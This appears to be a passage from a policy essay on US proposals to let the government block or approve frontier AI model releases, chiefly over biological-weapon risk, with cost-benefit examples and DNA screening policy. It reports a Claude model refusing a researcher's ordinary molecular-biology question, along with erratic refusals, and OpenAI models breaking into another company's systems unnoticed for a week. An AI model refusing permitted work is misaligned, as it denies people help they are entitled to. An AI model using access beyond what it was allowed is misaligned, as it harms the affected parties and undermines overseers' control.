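Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to Baker Botts. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

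As described, the draft omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the Commerce Department couldn't have used the radiological uplift found in the Amazon and Nemesys Insights trial to block the model tested. The FRONTIER Act covers all four types.

The party that asks a court for an order normally has to prove its case, so the Commerce Department would need evidence that the hypothetical model was dangerous. The virology scores would help, but the company's lawyers would point out that nobody had demonstrated uplift, and the company would probably win. Anthropic's models might be just as hard to block. Mythos 5 would stay on the market if a judge accepted Anthropic's assessment that it posed a low risk from novel weapons.

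Anthropic has an interest in how this power works because it lost 18 days of sales to an order that no judge approved. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the draft bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the developer could release the model while the judge was deciding. That delay would matter most for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after its release.

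In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would also give courts a role. They had not published its text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe and that the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The company would have to start the case, as under the FRONTIER Act, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to start it.

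The senators also want a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could breach that duty even if its model posed no imminent danger. Cruz has said that the talks concern biological and nuclear threats, and Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing. The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have, so the invented company could not yet know whether its virology scores would matter.

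### Approval before release

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require a company to get a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release each advanced model, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. This would reverse the burden of proof, because the government could withhold approval until the company satisfied it, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

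Nobody could get that approval at first, because the bill would pause development of the most powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. New federal departments usually take a long time to set up. If the invented model counted as advanced, its developer would have to wait even if it had reassuring evidence about biology, because no official could consider that evidence yet.

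The bill's name refers to a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) explains that superintelligence here means a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that is only good at virology would meet neither condition.

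But Casar says the bill would also ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons. Of these proposals, this would come closest to banning dangerous information itself. The ban's reach would depend on what counts as "help". If expert-level exam scores counted as proof that a model could help design a weapon, the ban would cover models that people already use. Casar also promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", so he presumably means something narrower.

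A developer might be able to make a banned model comply. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Filters and retraining might be enough for a hosted model, but if a model's weights are open, others might restore those capabilities by retraining it.

The Future of Life Institute published a similar proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. The institute names an author, Hamza Chaudhry, but no sponsor in Congress or bill number, so the proposal appears to be a text that the institute hopes a legislator will introduce. The invented model would need an independent test, but the institute doesn't explain in its summary how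 bad the result would have to be for a ban.

### Whether knowledge can be an "imminent" risk

People usually call a harm imminent when it is about to happen. Harm from a model's knowledge of virology would almost never meet that standard, because somebody would first have to want to use the knowledge, get past the filters, obtain materials and do months of laboratory work. Unless officials knew of a particular plot, they couldn't show that an attack was close. A law that required officials to show imminent harm in this sense would do little against dangerous information.

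The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to mass harm. Under these definitions, the risk must exist now or soon, but the attack doesn't have to be close. A model that would give people material help with a weapon could create a present risk on the day of its release, even if an attack would take two years to prepare.

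A developer could reasonably reply that, on this reading, nearly every catastrophic risk from a released model is "present", so the word "imminent" adds almost nothing, and courts try not to treat words in a statute as redundant. The power also appears in a section on emergency orders, which suggests that Congress would want it used rarely. But courts usually follow a definition Congress has written, so the broader reading seems somewhat more likely to prevail.

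The Secretary would also have to show that people could get the dangerous information out of the model, because the definition concerns a model "providing" assistance in the development or release of a weapon. For the invented model, that means showing that users could probably defeat the filters. Evidence from red-teaming would be more useful for this than an exam score.

The assistance also has to be "not publicly available". This phrase is in the bill's definition of the harm, separate from the exclusion for public information that the bill repeats from the state laws. The exclusion doesn't let a developer rely on other AI models, but the definition has no such limit, so a developer could argue that help from a rival's open-weight model is publicly available. If a court agreed, the comparison that Meta and Reflection AI used to justify their releases would become a legal defence.

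The word "material" leaves even more room for argument, because the bill sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. Suppose officials estimate that releasing the hypothetical model would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 50 victims from 1% to 1.1%. Somebody would have to decide whether an extra chance of 1 in 1,000 is material. One person might say it is because a serious outbreak could kill thousands, while another might consider it too small and uncertain to justify blocking a useful product.

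The Secretary would also have trouble getting better evidence in time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, which is too short for a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues'. The Secretary would have to decide whether to issue a final order using exams, computer-based tasks, expert red-teaming and perhaps a quick trial of written plans. A provisional order limiting unfiltered access to the invented model might well survive a hearing. A final order banning the model completely would be harder to defend while its uplift remained unproven.

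Baker Botts' account of Anthropic's draft leaves the same question open, because "near-term" could describe either the risk or the harm. A judge who applied it to the harm would almost never block a model because of the information it contains.

The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the FRONTIER Act for giving officials broad access to information but letting them act only on large events. A developer would have to report a loss of control over its model even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could stop the model only after finding a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is less of a problem for biological weapons, since a serious attack could easily harm more than 50 people, but the attack's probability and timing would be harder to prove.

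### What happens in January 2027

All the pending federal bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Members who still want them will have to reintroduce them and restart the committee process. The 2024 bill lapsed in the same way, weeks after five senators introduced it. ARI's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks* quoted the advocacy group's president calling that bill a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". That next Congress is now nearly over and has not created a power to block a release.

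Trahan has started preparing for the next one. On 19 November, she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The report also says it would override only state laws that are less strict. The July version would displace the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois more broadly, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

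Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She will need him less in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate on a bill. Trump has resisted new federal oversight of AI, and Congress could override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, which would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted.

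## The case for a legal prohibition

Members of Congress who reintroduce one of these bills in January will have to explain why the government, rather than the developer, should make the final decision on a release. The main arguments are older than the bills. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. The paper's 24 contributors, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, didn't necessarily endorse every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and listed licensing the release of models as one option. It also acknowledged that models didn't yet seem capable of posing severe risks to public safety.

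In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei says that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the real dangers, but that "now the risks are clearly here". His main example is hacking, and he says only that biological risks "may soon follow". For dangerous information about weapons, the case for a ban still depends mostly on arguments about who decides whether to release a model and what they stand to gain.

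### The developer gains and the public bears the harm

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts catastrophic misuse among the externalities of AI, which are costs that someone imposes on others without paying for them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant blamed "privatized profits but socialized harms" for developers' underinvestment in safety. That participant was writing about loss of control over AI, but the reasoning also fits a model that helps someone make a weapon.

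The argument's premises are that a release adds to the chance of serious harm and that the developer would pay only a small part of the cost. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and be worth another $3 billion to its users, but would add 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the release would leave society $6 billion worse off on average. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million, and the release looks very profitable to it.

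Opponents can reply that the developer doesn't receive all the benefits either. If the model sped up vaccine research and was worth $12 billion to its users, the same release would leave society better off, and someone who considered only the external harm would be wrong to block it.

A ban also isn't necessarily the right remedy for an externality. A tax or legal liability could make the developer pay for the risk and let it decide whether the release was still worthwhile. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that existing liability already gives companies a reason to be careful, and that preventive rules can add paperwork without settling what a responsible release looks like. But it agrees that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful share of their external costs, so the dispute is mostly about how to do that.

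### Competition wears down voluntary limits

A company might want to hold back a dangerous model but release it anyway because a competitor would otherwise take its customers. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this pressure can cancel out even an enormous danger. It concerns a race between two rivals to deploy artificial general intelligence, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Let *V* be the value of the market, of which the first company to launch gets 80% and the second gets 20%. Launching first costs an extra $2.7 billion. There is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which nobody earns anything and each company loses *D*. The expected payoffs in billions are:

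- launching first: 0.9 × 0.8*V* − 0.1*D* − 2.7
- launching second: 0.9 × 0.2*V* − 0.1*D*

The catastrophe costs each company the same whoever launches first, so the size of *D* doesn't affect which option a company prefers. Launching first pays when 0.54*V* is more than 2.7, which means the market is worth more than $5 billion.

A penalty that falls only on the first company to launch changes the result. If that company had to pay $27 billion after a catastrophe, launching first would make financial sense only in a market worth more than $10 billion. A ban would go further by removing the option for both companies.

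The result holds only if the rival will soon launch something equally dangerous. If one company's restraint could prevent the catastrophe, as it might for a company with a clear lead, *D* would matter again. A national ban can't remove pressure from competitors it doesn't cover.

Companies also sometimes accept delays without a law, even when they face competition. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company's systems, and a developer whose model gives dangerous biological advice may get no such warning before an attack.

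### Some harms are too large to compensate

Liability deters carelessness best when victims can prove who harmed them, the responsible company can pay, and money can repair most of the damage. A biological attack might meet none of these conditions. Investigators would have to find the attacker and show that the model had made a difference, which would be especially hard if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer. In the pandemic example, the developer's entire $50 billion would cover 0.5% of the damage, and money could not compensate the people who died.

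*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will spend less on checking their AI systems as the amount they expect to pay for failures falls, and will check as little as they can when that amount is close to zero. This prediction comes from an economic model, not from measurements of what developers spend. OpenAI also accepts that compensation isn't enough. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that policy should shift towards preventing harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward".

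A supporter of liability could argue that developers should put up the money in advance. *Strategic Preemption* proposes that a company set aside capital before deployment and get it back once the system has proved safe. Under this plan, the company would forfeit the capital for something that happens before a disaster, such as deploying an unsafe system without independent safety certification. That would avoid having to sue a bankrupt company after a pandemic. But a rule that takes a company's money for releasing an uncertified model is close to a licensing system.

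Another reply is that governments can prevent an attack at other points. Lehane (2026) endorsed a California bill on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The bill would make companies selling synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards. Anthropic (2026) wants governments to build defences that work regardless of where an attacker got help, according to its Advanced AI Framework. These measures would also protect people from attackers who use a foreign model or no model at all. They can't entirely replace checks on models, since screening DNA orders does nothing to prevent a chemical attack.

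The argument also leaves out how likely the harm is. If the release in the example added only 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a pandemic, the expected harm would be $1 billion and the release would be worth the risk, even though the pandemic would be just as irreversible. Nobody can currently tell whether this probability or the one originally used in the example is closer to the truth.

### A duty to test without a duty to pass

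Some proposals would make developers test their models but let them decide what to do about the results. The most detailed one from a developer is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026). It proposes that CAISI, once it has enough expertise and capacity, should evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

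Supporters of a ban object that the company deciding whether to release a model also profits from releasing it. This conflict of interest would matter less if test results were clear, but they often leave room for judgement, as they did with Mythos 5. A company under pressure to launch might honestly read unclear evidence as reassuring.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) criticizes OpenAI's paper and argues that an evaluator that can't veto a release is not really a gate. Khan thinks disclosure and later liability are workable for most risks, but not for a weapon of mass destruction, because liability can't undo an attack. The deadline makes this worse, since models would be released untested when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. A House bill implies a budget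 for CAISI of about $100 million a year, several times what it has now, but Khan warns that specialists and classified computing would still be hard to pay for.

In September 2026, ten House members from both parties made a related complaint, writing that the country couldn't rely on companies' "clearly risky testing protocols" and "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing that its own model had hacked Hugging Face. They asked for more oversight, security and transparency, but not specifically for a ban.

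OpenAI's approach has some advantages. A developer that released a model against CAISI's published advice would have to defend that choice to customers, investors and perhaps a jury. It also avoids giving officials a veto they could use for political reasons. Khan considers it legitimate to avoid giving a single government censor control over releases, but thinks doing so meaningfully reduces safety.

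A veto also wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if the companies wrote the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure AI's progress in improving itself, using data that the developers supply. Khan warns that a neutral law would in effect be industry's own system if it relied on industry's benchmarks. The same could happen with biology tests, many of which were designed by developers and their contractors.

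Anthropic's framework states that "self-assessment is not enough" and would require developers to hire independent evaluators, who could publish their disagreements. Because a company might look for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A government agency could act if a company failed to publish its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

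Even so, the main remedies Anthropic proposes might come too late for the model that caused the concern. They include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. The agency would rely partly on reports that companies publish when they release a model, so a dangerous model might already be public by the time the agency acted, and blocking the next release wouldn't help much.

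### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Supporters of prior approval often point out that governments already require it for other dangerous products. Amodei compares AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval for frontier AI, but says they need to put several other measures in place first.

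The comparison between AI models and aircraft holds in some important ways. An aircraft's maker knows far more about it than the passengers do, and a hidden fault could kill people who had no chance to inspect the aircraft. Passengers can't protect themselves by waiting for a few crashes and then choosing another manufacturer. A regulator can demand evidence before anyone is at risk, and its approval can help an honest company win customers' trust. The same could be true of an AI model that might help someone start an epidemic.

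Medicines are a worse comparison because a drug trial tests the intended use. Researchers count recoveries and side effects in patients who resemble those who will take the drug later. An evaluator of an AI model has to look for ways strangers could misuse it, without knowing their skills or methods. Those strangers will also look for weaknesses the evaluator missed.

Drug regulators sometimes consider misuse. American regulators ask the makers of some drugs that act on the brain to study the drugs' potential for abuse. But researchers can measure this fairly directly, for example by asking experienced drug users how much they like the effects. They can't run an equivalent study of an AI model, because it would need experienced bioterrorists as participants.

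Aviation regulators can also set a numerical standard, which is generally that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate because they know how often parts fail, and investigators learn from each crash. There have been too few biological attacks to estimate how much an AI model changes their frequency.

Nuclear plants may be the closest comparison because their operators have to consider deliberate attacks. American regulators specify the kind of attack a plant must withstand, and the operator has to show that its defences are adequate. An AI regulator could similarly define an attacker, such as a person with one university biology course and six months to question the model, and require the developer to show that its safeguards would hold. That would give the developer a clearer target than "unreasonable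 risk". The comparison is weaker for open-weight models because, unlike a guarded plant at a fixed site, they can be on thousands of computers within hours.

Cars generally don't need government approval before sale in the United States, despite Amodei's comparison. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and regulators can test the cars later and order a recall. A similar law for AI would require models to pass the tests without making every company wait for permission to release them. It could work for hosted models, which a developer can withdraw, but not for open weights.

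Drug approval can also be very slow. Amodei says that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, which he wants to speed up. Even a one-year review would outlast many AI models' time at the frontier, so an AI regulator would have to rely on quicker and therefore weaker evidence than a drug regulator does.

### What the large developers want

The table separates support for compulsory testing from support for a power to block a release. Only *Certified Safe*'s approach would require a regulator's approval before a model could go on the market.

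| Proposal | Compulsory testing | Power to block | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes, by CAISI | No | Release goes ahead after the deadline |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, by the developer and an independent evaluator | Yes, with several possible designs | Release goes ahead |
| *Certified Safe* | Yes | Yes | Release can't go ahead |

OpenAI has since asked for more regulation. In August, it wanted California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against the state's existing law a year earlier. On 9 September, Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules because AI-assisted AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He complained that the leading companies "largely set their own rules", and he wanted governments to agree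 on safety standards that would determine when development should slow or stop.

This sounds closer to a ban than OpenAI's June paper, but Lehane didn't say who could order a company to stop and referred readers to that paper for details. A week later, OpenAI backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would place independent evaluators inside leading companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. The article doesn't mention support for the bill's emergency orders.

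Some observers suspect that the large developers want rules that would burden their rivals. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI has both safety and business motives, since compulsory reviews would favour well-funded companies and might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei would face similar accusations. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems and could itself benefit from such rules, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's requests to California could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary.

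OpenAI used the same argument against regulation in 2025, when it told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". A $20 million testing programme would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in revenue and 1% for the invented company with $2 billion.

Both developers say their proposals would spare small companies. Lehane would limit the rules to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Anthropic's framework has the same revenue and spending thresholds as its draft bill, and covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These limits would protect most start-ups, but Khan points out that compulsory evaluations and audits could still act as a "tollbooth" for a company trying to join the leaders. Under Anthropic's spending test, a new competitor could have to pay for evaluations and audits before it had earned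 any revenue.

The suspicion applies to some rules more than others. Testing costs fall hardest on smaller companies, while a power to block the most dangerous models would probably affect the leading companies first, as Anthropic found in June. A ban could still protect the leaders if it applied only to new models, because companies that already had a model above the threshold could keep selling it, while later competitors couldn't release one just as capable.

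## Objections from weak evidence, test errors and lost benefits

A ban on dangerous models helps only if those models make an attack more likely and a test can identify them without blocking too many harmless ones. Critics doubt both, and some would rather put controls elsewhere, such as on the companies that make synthetic DNA.

### Does the model add to the danger?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for working out marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing tools, books and the internet already allow. Anyone who claims that a model is dangerous should:

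1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. establish how large the risk is without the model
3. describe the defences that already exist
4. give evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences
5. consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with AI
6. state what is uncertain and what the analysis assumes.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their steps for assessing misuse risk with open-weight models in mind, but the steps suit any model. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study of biological weapons skipped four steps, including assessing how large the risk already was and whether open models added to it. Kapoor and colleagues considered the studies insufficient to show that open models had made the world more dangerous, but didn't call them wrong.

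The steps don't always produce a reassuring answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators had added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, but that open models had added little to the risk of attackers automatically finding software flaws. The software finding is from February 2024, long before AI models broke into real companies' systems, so regulators would need to repeat such assessments as models improve.

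Sceptics argue that the facts needed to make biological weapons are already public, and that a lack of materials and skill stops people from making them. Kapoor and colleagues note that the accurate information open models could give about pandemic pathogens was already on the internet, and that controls on later stages of an attack might do more good. Six months later, experts from OpenAI, RAND and other institutions said that the language models of the time didn't increase the risk of a biological weapon, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024).

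The usual reply is that a model also speeds up the search for the right facts, explains them and suggests why an experiment failed, which is where a novice without a teacher is likely to get stuck.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' conversations from the laboratory trial in which access to chatbots made no clear difference. They found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. Models from 2026 gave accurate advice more often. This weakens the sceptics' case, because developers can fix bad advice more easily than novices can acquire hands-on skill, but only another trial could show whether novices would succeed with the better advice.

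Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is their opinion as scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they didn't test it in an experiment. If they are right, their argument may also weaken the case for a ban, because many people already have basic laboratory skills, and attacks may be rare more for lack of motive than for lack of knowledge.

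Models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the records up to the point where the scientists chose their next experiment, then made its own choice. The researchers marked that choice against 20 to 22 criteria. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. A novice following a published method would face easier decisions, so the low scores are only partly reassuring.

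In June 2026, Kapoor signed an open letter that calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but also says there is a real possibility that the knowledge barrier will erode (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Someone can therefore accept that the models of 2024 added little risk and still want precautions now.

Even a good estimate of marginal risk wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of release or account for what is lost by holding a model back.

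### The cost of mistakes

A test can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a safe one. If 5 of 100 new models were dangerous, a test that flagged 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones would, on average, flag 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and miss 1 dangerous model. Although the test seems fairly accurate, about 70% of the models it flagged would be safe.

Let *H* be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, minus the benefits that model would have brought, and let *B* be the benefit of releasing a safe one. Blocking every flagged model is worthwhile only if

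4*H* > 9.5*B*, or *H* > 2.4*B* (approximately).

The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. *H* would have to be more than 12 times *B* if only 1 of the 100 models were dangerous, but only more than half of *B* if 20 were.

Suppose that every model is worth $4 billion and that each dangerous one does $10 billion of expected harm, as in the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic. Blocking a model known to be dangerous would make sense. But blocking all 13.5 flagged models would prevent $40 billion of expected harm and give up $54 billion of benefits, a net loss of $14 billion.

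A slightly higher risk reverses the result. Blocking a dangerous model breaks even when the model would add about 1 in 740 to the chance of a pandemic, and nobody can estimate the added risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that figure.

Very rare disasters can also determine whether a ban does more good than harm. Suppose each dangerous model also brought a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. That would double the expected harm, and blocking every flagged model would leave society $26 billion better off. Supporters of a ban can reasonably say that ignoring such a possibility is reckless. But someone can always imagine a worse disaster with a smaller probability, so this argument could justify blocking almost any model. The same reasoning can also count against a ban, since one of the blocked safe models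 might have helped researchers stop a natural pandemic.

### Safeguards and second tests

A regulator could require safeguards for a model that a test flags instead of blocking it, or order a second test and block only the models that fail both. Suppose filters prevent 80% of the harm from a hosted model and reduce the benefits to its users by 10%. Suppose also that the second test catches 80% of the dangerous models that reach it and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The table compares these options, using $10 billion as the expected harm from each dangerous model.

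| Response to a flag | Models blocked | Dangerous models released without restrictions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the model | 13.5 | 1 | $14 billion loss |
| Block it if it fails a second, independent test | 4.15 | 1.8 | $15.4 billion gain |
| Block it if it fails a second test that repeats half of the false alarms | 7.95 | 1.8 | $0.2 billion gain |
| Require safeguards | 0 | 1 | $26.6 billion gain |

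Safeguards do best here because they cost little when the test is wrong. Blocking all flagged models would be better only if the expected harm from each dangerous model were above about $61 billion. Safeguards do much worse for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters. If safeguards prevented only 10% of the harm, they would cost $1.4 billion more than they saved, and the regulator would again have to choose between blocking the model and allowing its release.

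A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two multiple-choice exams might both flag any model good at ordinary biology, including safe ones. A trial with volunteers would be more independent of the first exam, but slower. If it held back the safe models for three months of their two-year life, the delay would cost almost $5 billion in the example. A second test also gives a dangerous model another chance to pass, which is why 1.8 of them get through instead of 1.

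All this assumes that a regulator knows how often its tests are wrong. To measure that, evaluators would need a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and no such set exists. The calculations also leave out the possibility that officials would misuse a veto for political ends, or that attackers would switch to a foreign model.

### What researchers would lose

Existing filters give some idea of how false alarms hinder researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six models to explain a method for removing human material from patients' samples, which helps laboratories identify the microbes in them by sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick scored the best answers from the open-weight models at 85%.

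One question can't show how often this happens, but the researcher also describes erratic refusals by earlier Claude models. Opus freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses in the same week that it declined to explain a basic term in genomics. Because other models answered Quick, the refusal did him little harm and would have done little to stop an attacker.

A ban would sacrifice more benefits than a filter, because it would also keep the model from programmers, lawyers and everyone else who never asks about biology. Some of these benefits are medical. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked and killed *E. coli*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. Biosecurity researchers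 could lose even more than other biologists, since they have to ask about dangerous pathogens to design defences against them.

Supporters can answer that a ban on public release needn't stop research. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A law could let institutions like this use models that it bars from public release.

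Vetted access to a hosted model would preserve much of the benefit for well-known laboratories. It would do less for a small company, a hospital in a poor country or a scientist whose work doesn't look like biology to the person vetting applications. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that developers' safety measures can rule out some research, and that scientists can't repeat an experiment once a company retires the model they used. Vetted access solves neither problem unless the developer agrees to relax its filters and keep old versions running.

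### Too few evaluators

Compulsory testing also needs people who understand both weapons and AI models, and public bodies have few of them. If a proper review takes ten people six weeks, an office of 36, the size of the European Commission's evaluation unit when its powers took effect, could review about 31 models a year by working every week of the year. That is fewer than a third of the models in the invented example.

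A regulator could handle more models with the same staff by starting with cheap, automated tests and having specialists review only the models that score high. In the example, that would leave 13 or 14 models for full review. The office could finish those in less than six months, leaving time to check the tests themselves.

The United States recently gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, another testing job without guaranteeing the money for it. NIST must now check the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

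Private firms could do some of the testing. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends expanding the American industry of third-party DNA screeners. Hopkins also lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, among the challenges. Private evaluation of AI models could grow in the same way, but the evaluators would draw on the same small group of specialists. A shortage of qualified people would therefore limit testing until universities and companies had trained more.

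### The burden on small developers

Testing can be expensive compared with training a small model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A $1 million biological evaluation would add a sixth to that cost, and a large trial with volunteers could cost more than the training.

Most of the American bills avoid this by exempting smaller models or companies, but that also exempts specialised biology tools like ESM3. A fairer rule might require developers to run a standard exam on every model with significant biological ability, and to run expensive tests only on models that score high. The exam costs little once someone has written the questions. The government could pay for the expensive tests when a developer couldn't afford them. That would protect competition, but it would add to the work of evaluators, who are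 already scarce.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Such screening predates concern about chatbots. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private organisations developed screening software for voluntary use soon afterwards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

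The June 2026 letter asks legislators to make screening compulsory for DNA suppliers and makers of machines that print DNA. It also asks that suppliers keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that screening costs AI developers little because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers. That gives the AI executives a reason to prefer screening to a ban on models, but several heads of DNA companies, which would have to bear the cost, also signed the letter.

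On 5 November, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA and DNA-printing machines only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST has checked, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

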